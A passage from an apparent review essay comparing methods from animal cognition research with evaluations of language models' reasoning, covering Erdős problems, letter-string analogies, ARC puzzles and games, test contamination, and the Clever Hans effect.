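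The test works only if the problems are still unsolved, which can be hard to establish. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. His 68 problems are less likely to have been solved already, because mathematicians have studied most of them extensively and would probably have noticed an existing solution.

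Open problems also get solved. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For later models, testers can leave out any problem solved before the model's training data ended.

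A new solution can consist of old methods. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. They say many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Bloom tried to avoid such problems, but he acknowledges that even a famous problem may have an easy solution that everyone has missed. Astra's proof for problem 548, a conjecture from 1962, was surprisingly short.

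The models could also consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so they did not have to rely on methods learned in training. The library may not have mattered much, since it had made no difference to accuracy on a related set of open problems.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models succeed by "approximate retrieval", meaning that a model that seems to reason is piecing together an answer from similar material in its training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite him and take a similar position. They allow that models can match abstract reasoning steps as well as words, but say this still falls short of formal reasoning. The evidence they cite includes a finding by Razeghi and others that models did better on items that were more common in the training data. Dziri and others found that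 when a model got a problem right, the full sequence of steps was much more likely to have occurred in its training data.

The usual reply is that learning mathematics means learning to apply known methods to new problems. Pupils who can do long division did not invent it, and teachers test them with new numbers to find out whether they can use the method. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly when they conclude that models such as Phi-2 can reason even though they have partly memorised GSM8K. Adamczewski and Bloom also hold that combining known techniques can be legitimate research.

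The two sides disagree partly because "approximate retrieval" can mean different things. For example, a model might retrieve the solution to a similar problem and adjust the wording and numbers without checking that the steps still apply. That would be a form of stimulus generalisation. The model should then make predictable mistakes when a problem resembles one type but belongs to another, as several models did on the kiwi problem.

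Alternatively, a model might retrieve a method and carry it out correctly whatever the numbers are. It would then be using a rule in the same sense as the pigeons. Wright's 20-peck birds presumably also had to remember what to do when they saw a new cartoon, and nobody would say this memory prevented them from matching. If Kambhampati's phrase also covers this case, retrieval is compatible with understanding the task.

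The school problems suggest that many models from 2024 often used the first kind of retrieval. Astra's proofs are much harder to explain that way. There was no solved version of problem 548 to adjust, and a proof with steps that did not apply would have failed the Lean check. Repeated attempts also produced different arguments, whereas a model reproducing a stored argument would more likely have given the same one each time. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct proofs among the four for problem 126, and three distinct arguments among the six for problem 74.

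Someone who favours retrieval could reply that Astra adapted arguments from other parts of mathematics. That may well be true, and mathematicians have not yet had time to work out how its proofs relate to earlier ones. But almost any proof resembles some earlier proof in some respect, so to test the claim, researchers need to choose a measure of resemblance before they see the results. Katz and colleagues could use human ratings of their pictures, but for a commercial model, researchers would need to know what was in the training data. Some have therefore tried to make both the problems and the methods unfamiliar, using secret sets of puzzles with rules invented for the test.

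## Puzzles whose rules are invented for the test

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string puzzles in the 1980s to study how people make analogies. For example, a solver might be told that *abc* changes to *abd* and have to decide what *pqrs* should change to. Most people would answer *pqrt*, because they would assume that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. But *pqrd* also fits, if the rule is to turn the last letter into a *d*. The rule can change with each puzzle, and the solver has to work it out from a single example, whereas a pigeon in a matching experiment or a network that adds numbers needs the same rule on every trial.

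In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students. Some puzzles required adding the next letter of a sequence, and others required removing a repeated letter or putting the letters in order. In harder puzzles, the solver had to apply a rule shown with letters to numbers or to a string that ran backwards. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. It also roughly matched or beat people on three other kinds of analogy. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training on the problems.

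Critics replied that the puzzles might not have been so new to GPT-3, because its training data must have contained the alphabet many times, and perhaps similar puzzles.

### Unfamiliar alphabets

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and gave GPT-3 the new order in the prompt. One of their alphabets begins *x y l k w b f z t* and later contains the sequence *q a h v g m*.

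Suppose *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the solver must change *k w b f* in the same way. Only the last letter has changed, from *v* to *m*. In this alphabet, *g* comes between them, so the rule is to move the last letter two places on. The two letters after *f* are *z* and *t*, so the answer is *k w b t*. A wrong answer can show how the solver reached it, as in the experiments that set similarity against a rule. A solver that found the rule but applied it to the ordinary alphabet would answer *k w b h*, and one that copied the new letter from the example would answer *k w b m*.

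Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. About 260 people recruited online attempted the puzzles, as did three models. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, where people also did badly.

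Lewis and Mitchell also altered another of the 2023 tests, in which the solver fills in the blank in a grid of digits. For example, each row might contain 2, 5 and 6 in a different order.

| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, average over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit grids, blank at the bottom right | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank in a random place | 77% | 48% |
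| Grids with symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

GPT-4 did well on grids containing symbols, so unfamiliar symbols alone were not a problem. Moving the blank lowered its score by 33 points, although the patterns were the same and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases that Lewis and Mitchell checked. When the blank is at the end, a model can treat the grid as text to continue, as it was trained to do. GPT-4 may have relied on this more than people did.

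### Counting or analogy

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had failed at counting rather than analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. On the puzzle above, it wrote code to look up the positions, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from 0), and moved *f* from position 6 to 8.

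With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles that had one-letter steps and 30 of 60 that had two-letter steps. Its accuracy was not reliably different from people's, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The mistakes also fit the counting explanation. On one type of puzzle with two-letter steps, GPT-4 got only one of ten right, and that was the only one in which it used code to measure the step.

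Lewis and Mitchell disagree that a solver needs to count. To find the letter after *f*, a solver can look for *f* in the list and read the next letter, without knowing that *f* is seventh. They had tested the models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even with shuffled letters and symbols. Their simplest puzzles required steps of only one letter, so difficulty with counting can hardly be the main reason GPT-4 failed them. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain why moving the blank in a digit grid made such a difference.

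They also object that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Once the letters are numbers, the solver may see 5 6 7 8 change to 5 6 7 9 and have to change 21 22 23 24 in the same way. Hofstadter never meant his puzzles to involve arithmetic. But translating a problem into a familiar form is a respectable way to solve it, and the method works with any alphabet, so it counts as a rule in the sense used here.

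A more serious weakness is that Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. GPT-4 with code could also write out its reasoning, whereas GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer. Writing out the steps might have helped even without a program. Either way, GPT-4 could solve many of these puzzles under some conditions. Its earlier failures therefore showed that it could not reliably solve them when it had to answer at once, but not that it lacked the ability altogether.

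Psychologists have had the same dispute about infants, which Melanie Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. Piaget saw that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they did not know it still existed. Later researchers argued that the babies did know, but forgot to search or could not coordinate the movements. To decide between such explanations, an experimenter has to remove the suspected obstacle without changing the rest of the task.

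The models in these experiments are now old. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two other models alongside adults and children aged seven to nine, using the ordinary alphabet, the Greek one and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models did poorly compared with people on the unfamiliar versions. Current models usually reason at length before answering and can often run code, so they would probably do much better on shuffled alphabets. This is an inference from GPT-4's results with code, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

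### Coloured grids and secret test sets

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a larger collection of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "cut out whatever is inside the largest rectangle", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and up to ten colours.

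Chollet wanted to measure what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to skill at a practised task. He therefore designed the puzzles to need only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, how to count a few things, and what "inside" means. He also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret, so that neither a program nor its designers could prepare for their rules. A held-out set of sums tests whether a network can apply the rule it has learned, but each secret ARC puzzle requires the solver to find a rule.

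These puzzles remained difficult for trained systems for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's contest offered a $600,000 prize for reaching 85%, and the best entry scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different secret set of 100 puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

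Since the puzzles were secret, o3 could not have memorised the answers. But a correct grid does not reveal which rule produced it.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

Mitchell's group studied this with simpler puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set built around 16 basic concepts, such as "above and below" and "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, or 480 grids in all. Beger, Yi and colleagues gave these puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), and asked each model to state its rule as well as produce the grid. They compared the models' rules with those people had written in the earlier study.

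The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule used the concept behind the task. An unintended rule also fitted all the examples, but without using that concept. An incorrect rule did not fit the examples. The table covers only the rules that accompanied correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
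| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

People gave the intended rule 91% of the time when unclear and missing rules were left out. Mitchell sums up the comparison as about 70% for the models and 90% for people.

One task shows how a rule other than the intended one can give the right answer. The solver sees a row of colours and has to return the one in the middle. Models receive the row as text, with a number for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Suppose the row is red, green, yellow, written as 2 3 4. Each number appears once and the second smallest is 3, so both rules give green. If the order were 4 2 3, the middle number would be 2, but Claude's rule would still give 3.

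Claude was using a rule here that covers any row of colours. But the numbers are only labels, and sorting them has nothing to do with position. Similarly, the pigeons may have judged the variety in an array of icons, and the networks compared colour and texture instead of shape. With only a few examples, several rules will nearly always fit, and a single test grid may not distinguish between them. It did in one task, where the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size and colour number and removing the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong test grid.

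People's advantage is less certain than the gap between 70% and 90% suggests, because nearly a fifth of their rules were unclear or missing. People would score 74%, the same as the models, if all of these were unintended or wrong, and 93% if all were intended. People also saw coloured images, so they had no numbers to sort. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the numbers might take similar shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They mainly object to treating high scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that objection does not depend on how people would do with numbers.

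A model may also state a rule other than the one it used. In the relational matching experiment, GPT-4 restated the rule correctly and still chose wrongly. Here, the grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. That makes the rules a reasonable guide to how the model solved the puzzle, although it could have found the grid in some other way and described it afterwards. But when the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, the stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

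### Ten test grids for one rule

More test grids can expose a rule that works only by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks, with three examples and ten test grids each, for the same 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 of these tasks by hand and used them to test eight language models whose weights anyone can download. The new tasks were also a precaution in case the models had trained on the original ones, which had been public since 2023.

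The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% of grids correct, but no model got all ten grids right on as many as 24% of the tasks. If a model with an average of 63.5% either had the right rule and applied it perfectly or always failed, it would get all ten right on 63.5% of tasks. If every grid were an independent gamble with the same chance of success, the figure would be

0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or 1%. The true figure may therefore reflect a mixture of fully solved tasks and tasks where the model had a rule that worked only for some grids. Slips could also account for part of it, because one wrong cell makes a grid wrong. Mondorf and colleagues' scores alone do not separate faulty rules from slips.

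The models did relatively well on tasks about position, such as finding the centre, and badly on counting and ordering. On "same and different", the best score was 44%. When the researchers examined the models' internal activity, they found that tasks grouped mainly by what happened to the objects, such as moving or recolouring, even where the detailed rules were very different. Tasks grouped much less by the concepts they were meant to test. This suggests that the models represent general features of the tasks, but not quite the ones the designers had in mind.

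### Seeing the rule but failing to draw the grid

Beger and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where a model has the right rule but gives a wrong answer. When they supplied the puzzles as images, o3's accuracy fell from 76% to 29%, and the other two models scored below 7%. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids, Claude for 14% and Gemini for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image, so they could not produce the correct answer even when they had the right rule.

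In this case, the rules the models stated are direct evidence that an obstacle in the task explains part of the failure, but it does not explain all of it. For most of the grids, the models also failed to state the intended rule, perhaps because they had misread the examples as well. Running code helped o3 with images, where its accuracy was only 6% without code, but made no such difference with text, as one would expect if perceiving the images was the main difficulty.

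### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC contests, released the third version of the test in March 2026. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it had promised "never-before-seen interactive environments". These are small games on a 64-by-64 grid. They come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private ones for the contest.

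The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it meets a game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, this total includes the actions spent exploring as well as those spent carrying out a plan. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Levels that it does not complete earn nothing, and later levels count for more. To set the standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

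Unlike an animal in a first-trial test, the player is supposed to learn from feedback, and the score measures how little feedback the player needs. Thomas and Noble's rats, which did no better than chance on the first trial but much better on the second, would do quite well by this standard.

Only actions count against the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can compute for any length of time between actions. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it does.

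When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September. That run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that passes a game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that Astra can reuse its earlier work.

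OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which described a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the two memory settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. This is the same kind of argument as Webb's about counting, but the evidence is stronger here because the settings let the model remember what it has already worked out, as a person playing would. They do not tell it anything about the game or translate the game into an easier one.

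Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with its reasoning set to "none", and 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that Astra could not work out how the games functioned.

The standard score still matters for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should be able to manage with only its own notes. That requirement may be reasonable, but it means the benchmark tests note-taking as well as learning.

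On OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a system that could finish the games to need far more exploration than people. Astra's notes give some idea of how it avoided this. It recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identified coloured mechanisms.

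### Practice on similar puzzles

If ARC Prize has kept the solutions to the semi-private games secret, Astra could not have had access to them. But the public games show what the semi-private ones are like, so a company could build many similar games and train a model on those. The model would then be tested on unfamiliar rules in a familiar kind of game. Astra's scores cannot show whether it was trained this way.

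Some evidence suggests that models have become used to the earlier ARC puzzles. Beger and colleagues took public puzzles from the first two versions and replaced the usual digits with symbols (0 became an exclamation mark, for example), but kept the rules the same. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version.

| Public puzzles | Usual digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| First version of ARC | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
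| Second version of ARC | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had tuned GPT-5.2 to grids written in digits. Since these puzzles were public, the model might also have remembered some of the grids, and the symbols would have made them harder to recognise. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and models may handle digits better than punctuation for reasons unrelated to ARC. Still, GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability when symbols replaced the digits. On the first version, it solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles with symbols it had probably never seen used that way.

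Success on a hidden game would still be meaningful if a model had practised on other games. The pigeons that matched new cartoons had practised matching 152 others, and nobody discounts their success for that reason. Raventós's networks needed training on thousands of formulas before they could work out new ones. A model that had practised on thousands of games might learn to try each action once, notice what moves and look for a goal, but it would still have to discover how each new game worked. People also bring experience to the test, often including years of playing video games.

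But the result would then show only that the model can learn new games of this type quickly, not that it can do the same with any unfamiliar task. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones. The two sets therefore seem to differ in ways that affect scores, though this evidence comes from one entrant with a much weaker model. ARC Prize also notes that all the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

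A useful further test would keep the hidden games but change the format in which the model receives them, much as Lewis and Mitchell replaced letters with symbols. People would play the altered versions too. If Astra's scores fell and people's did not, practice with the usual format would be a likely explanation.

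## Which criteria from animal research carry over to machine learning

Katz, Wright and Bodily wrote their criteria for animals whose training they had controlled from the first trial. People who test a language model have usually never seen the text it learned from. But they can start the model afresh for every question, which is impossible with a pigeon, and sometimes they can also examine its weights. Some criteria are therefore harder to apply to machines and others easier. The table also requires that the tester not give the answer away, which animal researchers now take for granted.

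| Criterion | What it excludes in animals | What differs in machines | Form it should take for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Remembered responses to trained items | The training data may be secret | Items written after the model's release, or a search of its training data |
| Dissimilar items | Stimulus generalisation | Human judgments of similarity may not match the model's | Items for which resemblance and the rule give different answers |
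| No repetition | Learning during the test | Fixed weights can't learn, but prompts, repeated attempts and later training bring repetition back | A fresh prompt for each item, no feedback, and test items that stay private |
| Accuracy equal to baseline | Partial use of the rule, mixed with memory or guessing | A network may remember its training items perfectly | Equal accuracy on seen and unseen items of the same difficulty |
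| No cues from the tester | Reading the answer from the questioner's behaviour | The cue may be in the prompt or the answer options | The same question with the suspected cue removed |

### New items

An experimenter can check laboratory records to see whether a pigeon saw a picture in training. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have to rely on problems written after its release. But some developers publish their training data, which lets outsiders search everything the model learned from. Nobody has such a complete record for an animal, because animals also learn outside experiments.

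OLMoTrace, a search tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, finds passages in the training data that contain the same strings of words as a model's answer. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A long, unusual match suggests that the model may have copied the passage. The absence of a match is weaker evidence that the answer is original, because the model could have reworded a passage from the training data.

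Other tools estimate a training document's influence, meaning how much it affected the probability of an answer. Retraining the model without the document would measure this directly, but doing so for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Researchers therefore approximate influence from how each document would change the weights. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they mostly differed from question to question. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. They often demonstrated a method, in formulas or code, and the same document tended to be influential for many questions of the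 same type.

One would expect that difference if the models had learned facts one by one but learned a procedure for the mathematics. However, the estimates are approximate, and the researchers searched only a sample of the training data, so the rest may have contained some of the missing answers.

### Dissimilar items

The human ratings that Katz and colleagues used may not reflect how similar pictures look to animals, and there is direct evidence of such a mismatch for machines. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes networks that identify objects in photographs about as accurately as people, but whose accuracy collapses when the photographs are altered in ways people can't see. A person would rate the original and altered photographs as identical, but they are evidently very different to the network.

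Human ratings can also overstate how different items are to a network. The networks that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on coloured shapes relied largely on colour and texture, so a tester who chose new objects for their unfamiliar shapes would have varied a feature that had little effect on the networks' responses.

Researchers could instead measure similarity inside a network by comparing its activity for two items. But two pictures may produce similar activity in one layer and different activity in another, and it is not obvious which layer matters for the task. The patterning experiments suggest a way to test generalisation without an exact scale of similarity. The new pair IJ contains both I and J, so it resembles them on almost any measure, but the rule requires the opposite response.

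### No repetition

A model with fixed weights meets this criterion more fully than any animal can if each item comes in a fresh prompt, without feedback on earlier answers. Feedback is a problem only when the test is meant to measure what the model already knew, which is not the aim of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Repeated attempts matter when the tester counts a question as solved if any of them succeeds. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right 25% of the time. With four independent guesses, the probability that at least one is right is

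1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68,

so the model would appear to solve 68% of the questions. Averaging the attempts, as MathArena does, leaves the expected score at 25%. Counting the best attempt is more reasonable for proofs that a computer checks, since a guess will almost never pass.

Repetition can also happen between models. A company may train its next model on a published test, or compare many versions on the test and release the one that scores best. Suppose that 20 versions are equally good, that the test has a standard error of 5 points, and that their errors are independent. The highest-scoring version will typically score about 9 points above its true level. Each version was tested only once, but the company used the results as feedback, so the test is no longer a fair measure of the version it chose.

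### Accuracy equal to baseline

A network that has memorised its training set has a baseline of 100% on trained items, and it may score lower on new items only because it can't have memorised them. For most language models, there is no list of trained items from which to calculate a baseline.

The best baseline comes from randomly choosing which items go into the training data, as Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*. The items the model has seen are then no easier on average than those it hasn't, so any difference in accuracy must come from having seen them. Outsiders can't do this with a finished model, so they have to write new items that match an old test in difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

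If the new items are altered versions of old ones, the changes may make them harder for anyone. Testing people on both versions shows how large a drop to expect, provided people and models get the same preparation. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a comparison where the preparation differed. Lakretz and others had found that people beat language models on the grammar of sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

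### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, would have met all of these criteria. According to Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, he answered by tapping his hoof, and could apparently read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected that his trainer was signalling, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were real.

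In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans had learned to keep tapping until the questioner's expression changed. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. People changed expression without meaning to, and Pfungst could not stop doing it even when he tried.

New questions would not have exposed Hans, because a questioner who knew the answer gave it away whether the sum was old or new. He could have shown full transfer to new kinds of sums on the first trial by using the same rule about questioners' faces. To expose him, Pfungst had to remove the cue and keep the questions the same.

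The pigeons that sorted tissue slides had no questioner to watch, but they could still have sorted new slides by their resemblance to the training slides. The Clever Hans effect and stimulus generalisation are therefore separate problems, and a test needs a control for each.

Voudouris and colleagues also compare image networks that rely on texture to Clever Hans, but texture is a feature of the photograph and nobody is signalling with it. Pictures in which texture and shape point to different objects would reveal this reliance, but using a tester who didn't know the answers would not. For a language model, a closer equivalent to the questioner's face would be a prompt that hints at the expected answer, or a multiple-choice test in which the right option is usually the longest. A tester can check for the length cue by hiding the question and seeing whether the model still picks the right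 option. Similarly, leaving out the sample would have shown that Farrer's chimpanzees weren't relying on it.

Mitchell's essay also describes a cue that experimenters accidentally built into a display. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants usually reached for the helper. In 2012, Scarf and others noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they varied which scene included the bouncing, the infants tended to choose the character from that scene. If the climber bounced in both scenes, they showed no preference. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study and found no reliable preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks that AI research has too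 few exchanges of this kind, in which researchers keep testing other explanations of a result.

### Retraining a model and looking inside it

Experiments on machines allow some controls that experiments on animals do not. Dasgupta and colleagues trained face-recognition networks with and without photographs of blond women to see what difference those photographs made, whereas an experimenter can't erase a pigeon's experience of certain pictures and train it again. Nanda and colleagues separated memory from computation inside their addition network.

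These controls are least available for the models people argue about most. Retraining a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive, and its weights are usually secret. Researchers can retrain small models instead, but a small model may learn to do the same task differently.

### Proposals for using animal methods

Rane and colleagues argue in *Position* that researchers who test language models should adopt experimental designs from animal cognition research. Mitchell's essay, which builds partly on their principles, asks researchers to run control experiments, vary test items, guard against their tendency to see human qualities in machines, investigate how a system gets its answers, and report failures.

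She also recommends studying errors. For example, researchers found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words than on an equivalent task with a likely answer. An overall score would hide this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a similar proposal by Taylor and others, who call it "signature testing". They argue that many processes can produce success on any one task, so researchers should also look for the errors and biases that a particular process would cause.

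Voudouris and colleagues want researchers to use the same methods to avoid underestimating machines. In their example, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows a dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to look behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the dogs had followed the container because it distracted them, and dogs did better on other tests of the same ability.

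Their example for language models is arithmetic. A model may receive a common number such as 100 as a single token, with no separate digits. The numbers in a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 can then be split into chunks that don't line up in columns, and the model may fail for that reason. Models do much better on arithmetic when testers reduce this problem.

Tests designed for animals can mislead when applied to machines because they were built around the likely weaknesses of animals. A pigeon may fail a test because a new picture frightens it, but fear is not a plausible reason for a language model to fail. A tester who guards against fear and fatigue may overlook errors caused by how a model splits text into tokens. Millière and Rathkopf describe several other ways a test can hide a model's ability.

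A test may demand a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank tested whether models knew that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Asking a model which sentence was better required it to judge grammar explicitly. Models often did better when Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two sentences. A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Geiping and others built a model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

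Someone could blame an extra demand for any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf propose that the cause of the failure must lie outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. The distinction is sensible, but researchers usually don't know which parts those are. In practice they have to remove the demand they suspect and see whether performance recovers.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a method because people don't use it. If a model has a general procedure for addition, they argue, it can add, even if the procedure is nothing like a person's. By that standard, Nanda's network could do modular addition, even though it did so by adding angles. Claude's rule of sorting colour numbers to find the middle of a row falls short of the standard because it isn't general, whether or not a person would use it.

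Researchers also disagree about which explanation to assume until there is evidence against it. Animal researchers have often preferred learned associations to reasoning when both fit the results, citing a principle called Morgan's Canon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers reject the usual justification, that simpler explanations are better. On another reading, the principle relies on evolution. Associative learning is ancient and widespread, so any given animal probably has it, while more complex abilities are rarer. This evolutionary argument gives no reason to assume that a language model has only memorised its answers, so the evidence has to come from measuring what models memorise.

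Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who attribute a model's performance to memory often provide no evidence of how much the model relied on it. They add that people use memory too, including on tests meant to measure reasoning. These are fair objections to broad dismissals of language models, but testers still need new items, because anyone who reports a high score on a public test has to show that memory did not produce it.

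### Monkeys that may decline a trial

Researchers have already applied one kind of animal experiment to language models. It tests whether an animal can tell when it is likely to be wrong, by letting it decline a trial.

Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, trained 12 monkeys to find a circle of a particular size among three others. Trials were harder when the circles were closer in size. A correct choice earned two food pellets, and a wrong one led to a delay. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could decline and receive one pellet. If its probability of being right is *p*, attempting the trial earns 2*p* pellets on average, so declining earns more when *p* is below 0.5. On the hardest trials all four circles were identical, so *p* was 0.25.

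Eight of the monkeys learned to decline the hardest trials more often than the easiest. But a monkey could do this without any sense of being unsure. Brown distinguishes public cues, which an observer could use, from private ones, which only the animal has. The similarity of the circles was a public cue, and a monkey could have learned that declining was the better choice when the circles looked alike. If each monkey had sensed which particular trials it would get wrong, it should have been more accurate on the trials it accepted than on equally hard trials it could not decline. Brown found no such difference.

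She therefore trained the monkeys on new tasks without the option to decline, then introduced the option and analysed only the first session. In the final two tasks, the monkeys had to remember for up to 48 seconds which of four familiar pictures they had just seen.

| New task | Monkeys | Did they decline more when the trial was harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | Not reliably, and they declined 69% of trials overall |
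| Length of an arc | 7 | More on the hardest than the easiest, but no reliable trend overall |
| Rotation | 7 | Yes |
| Memory, with the option shown during the test | 7 | Yes |
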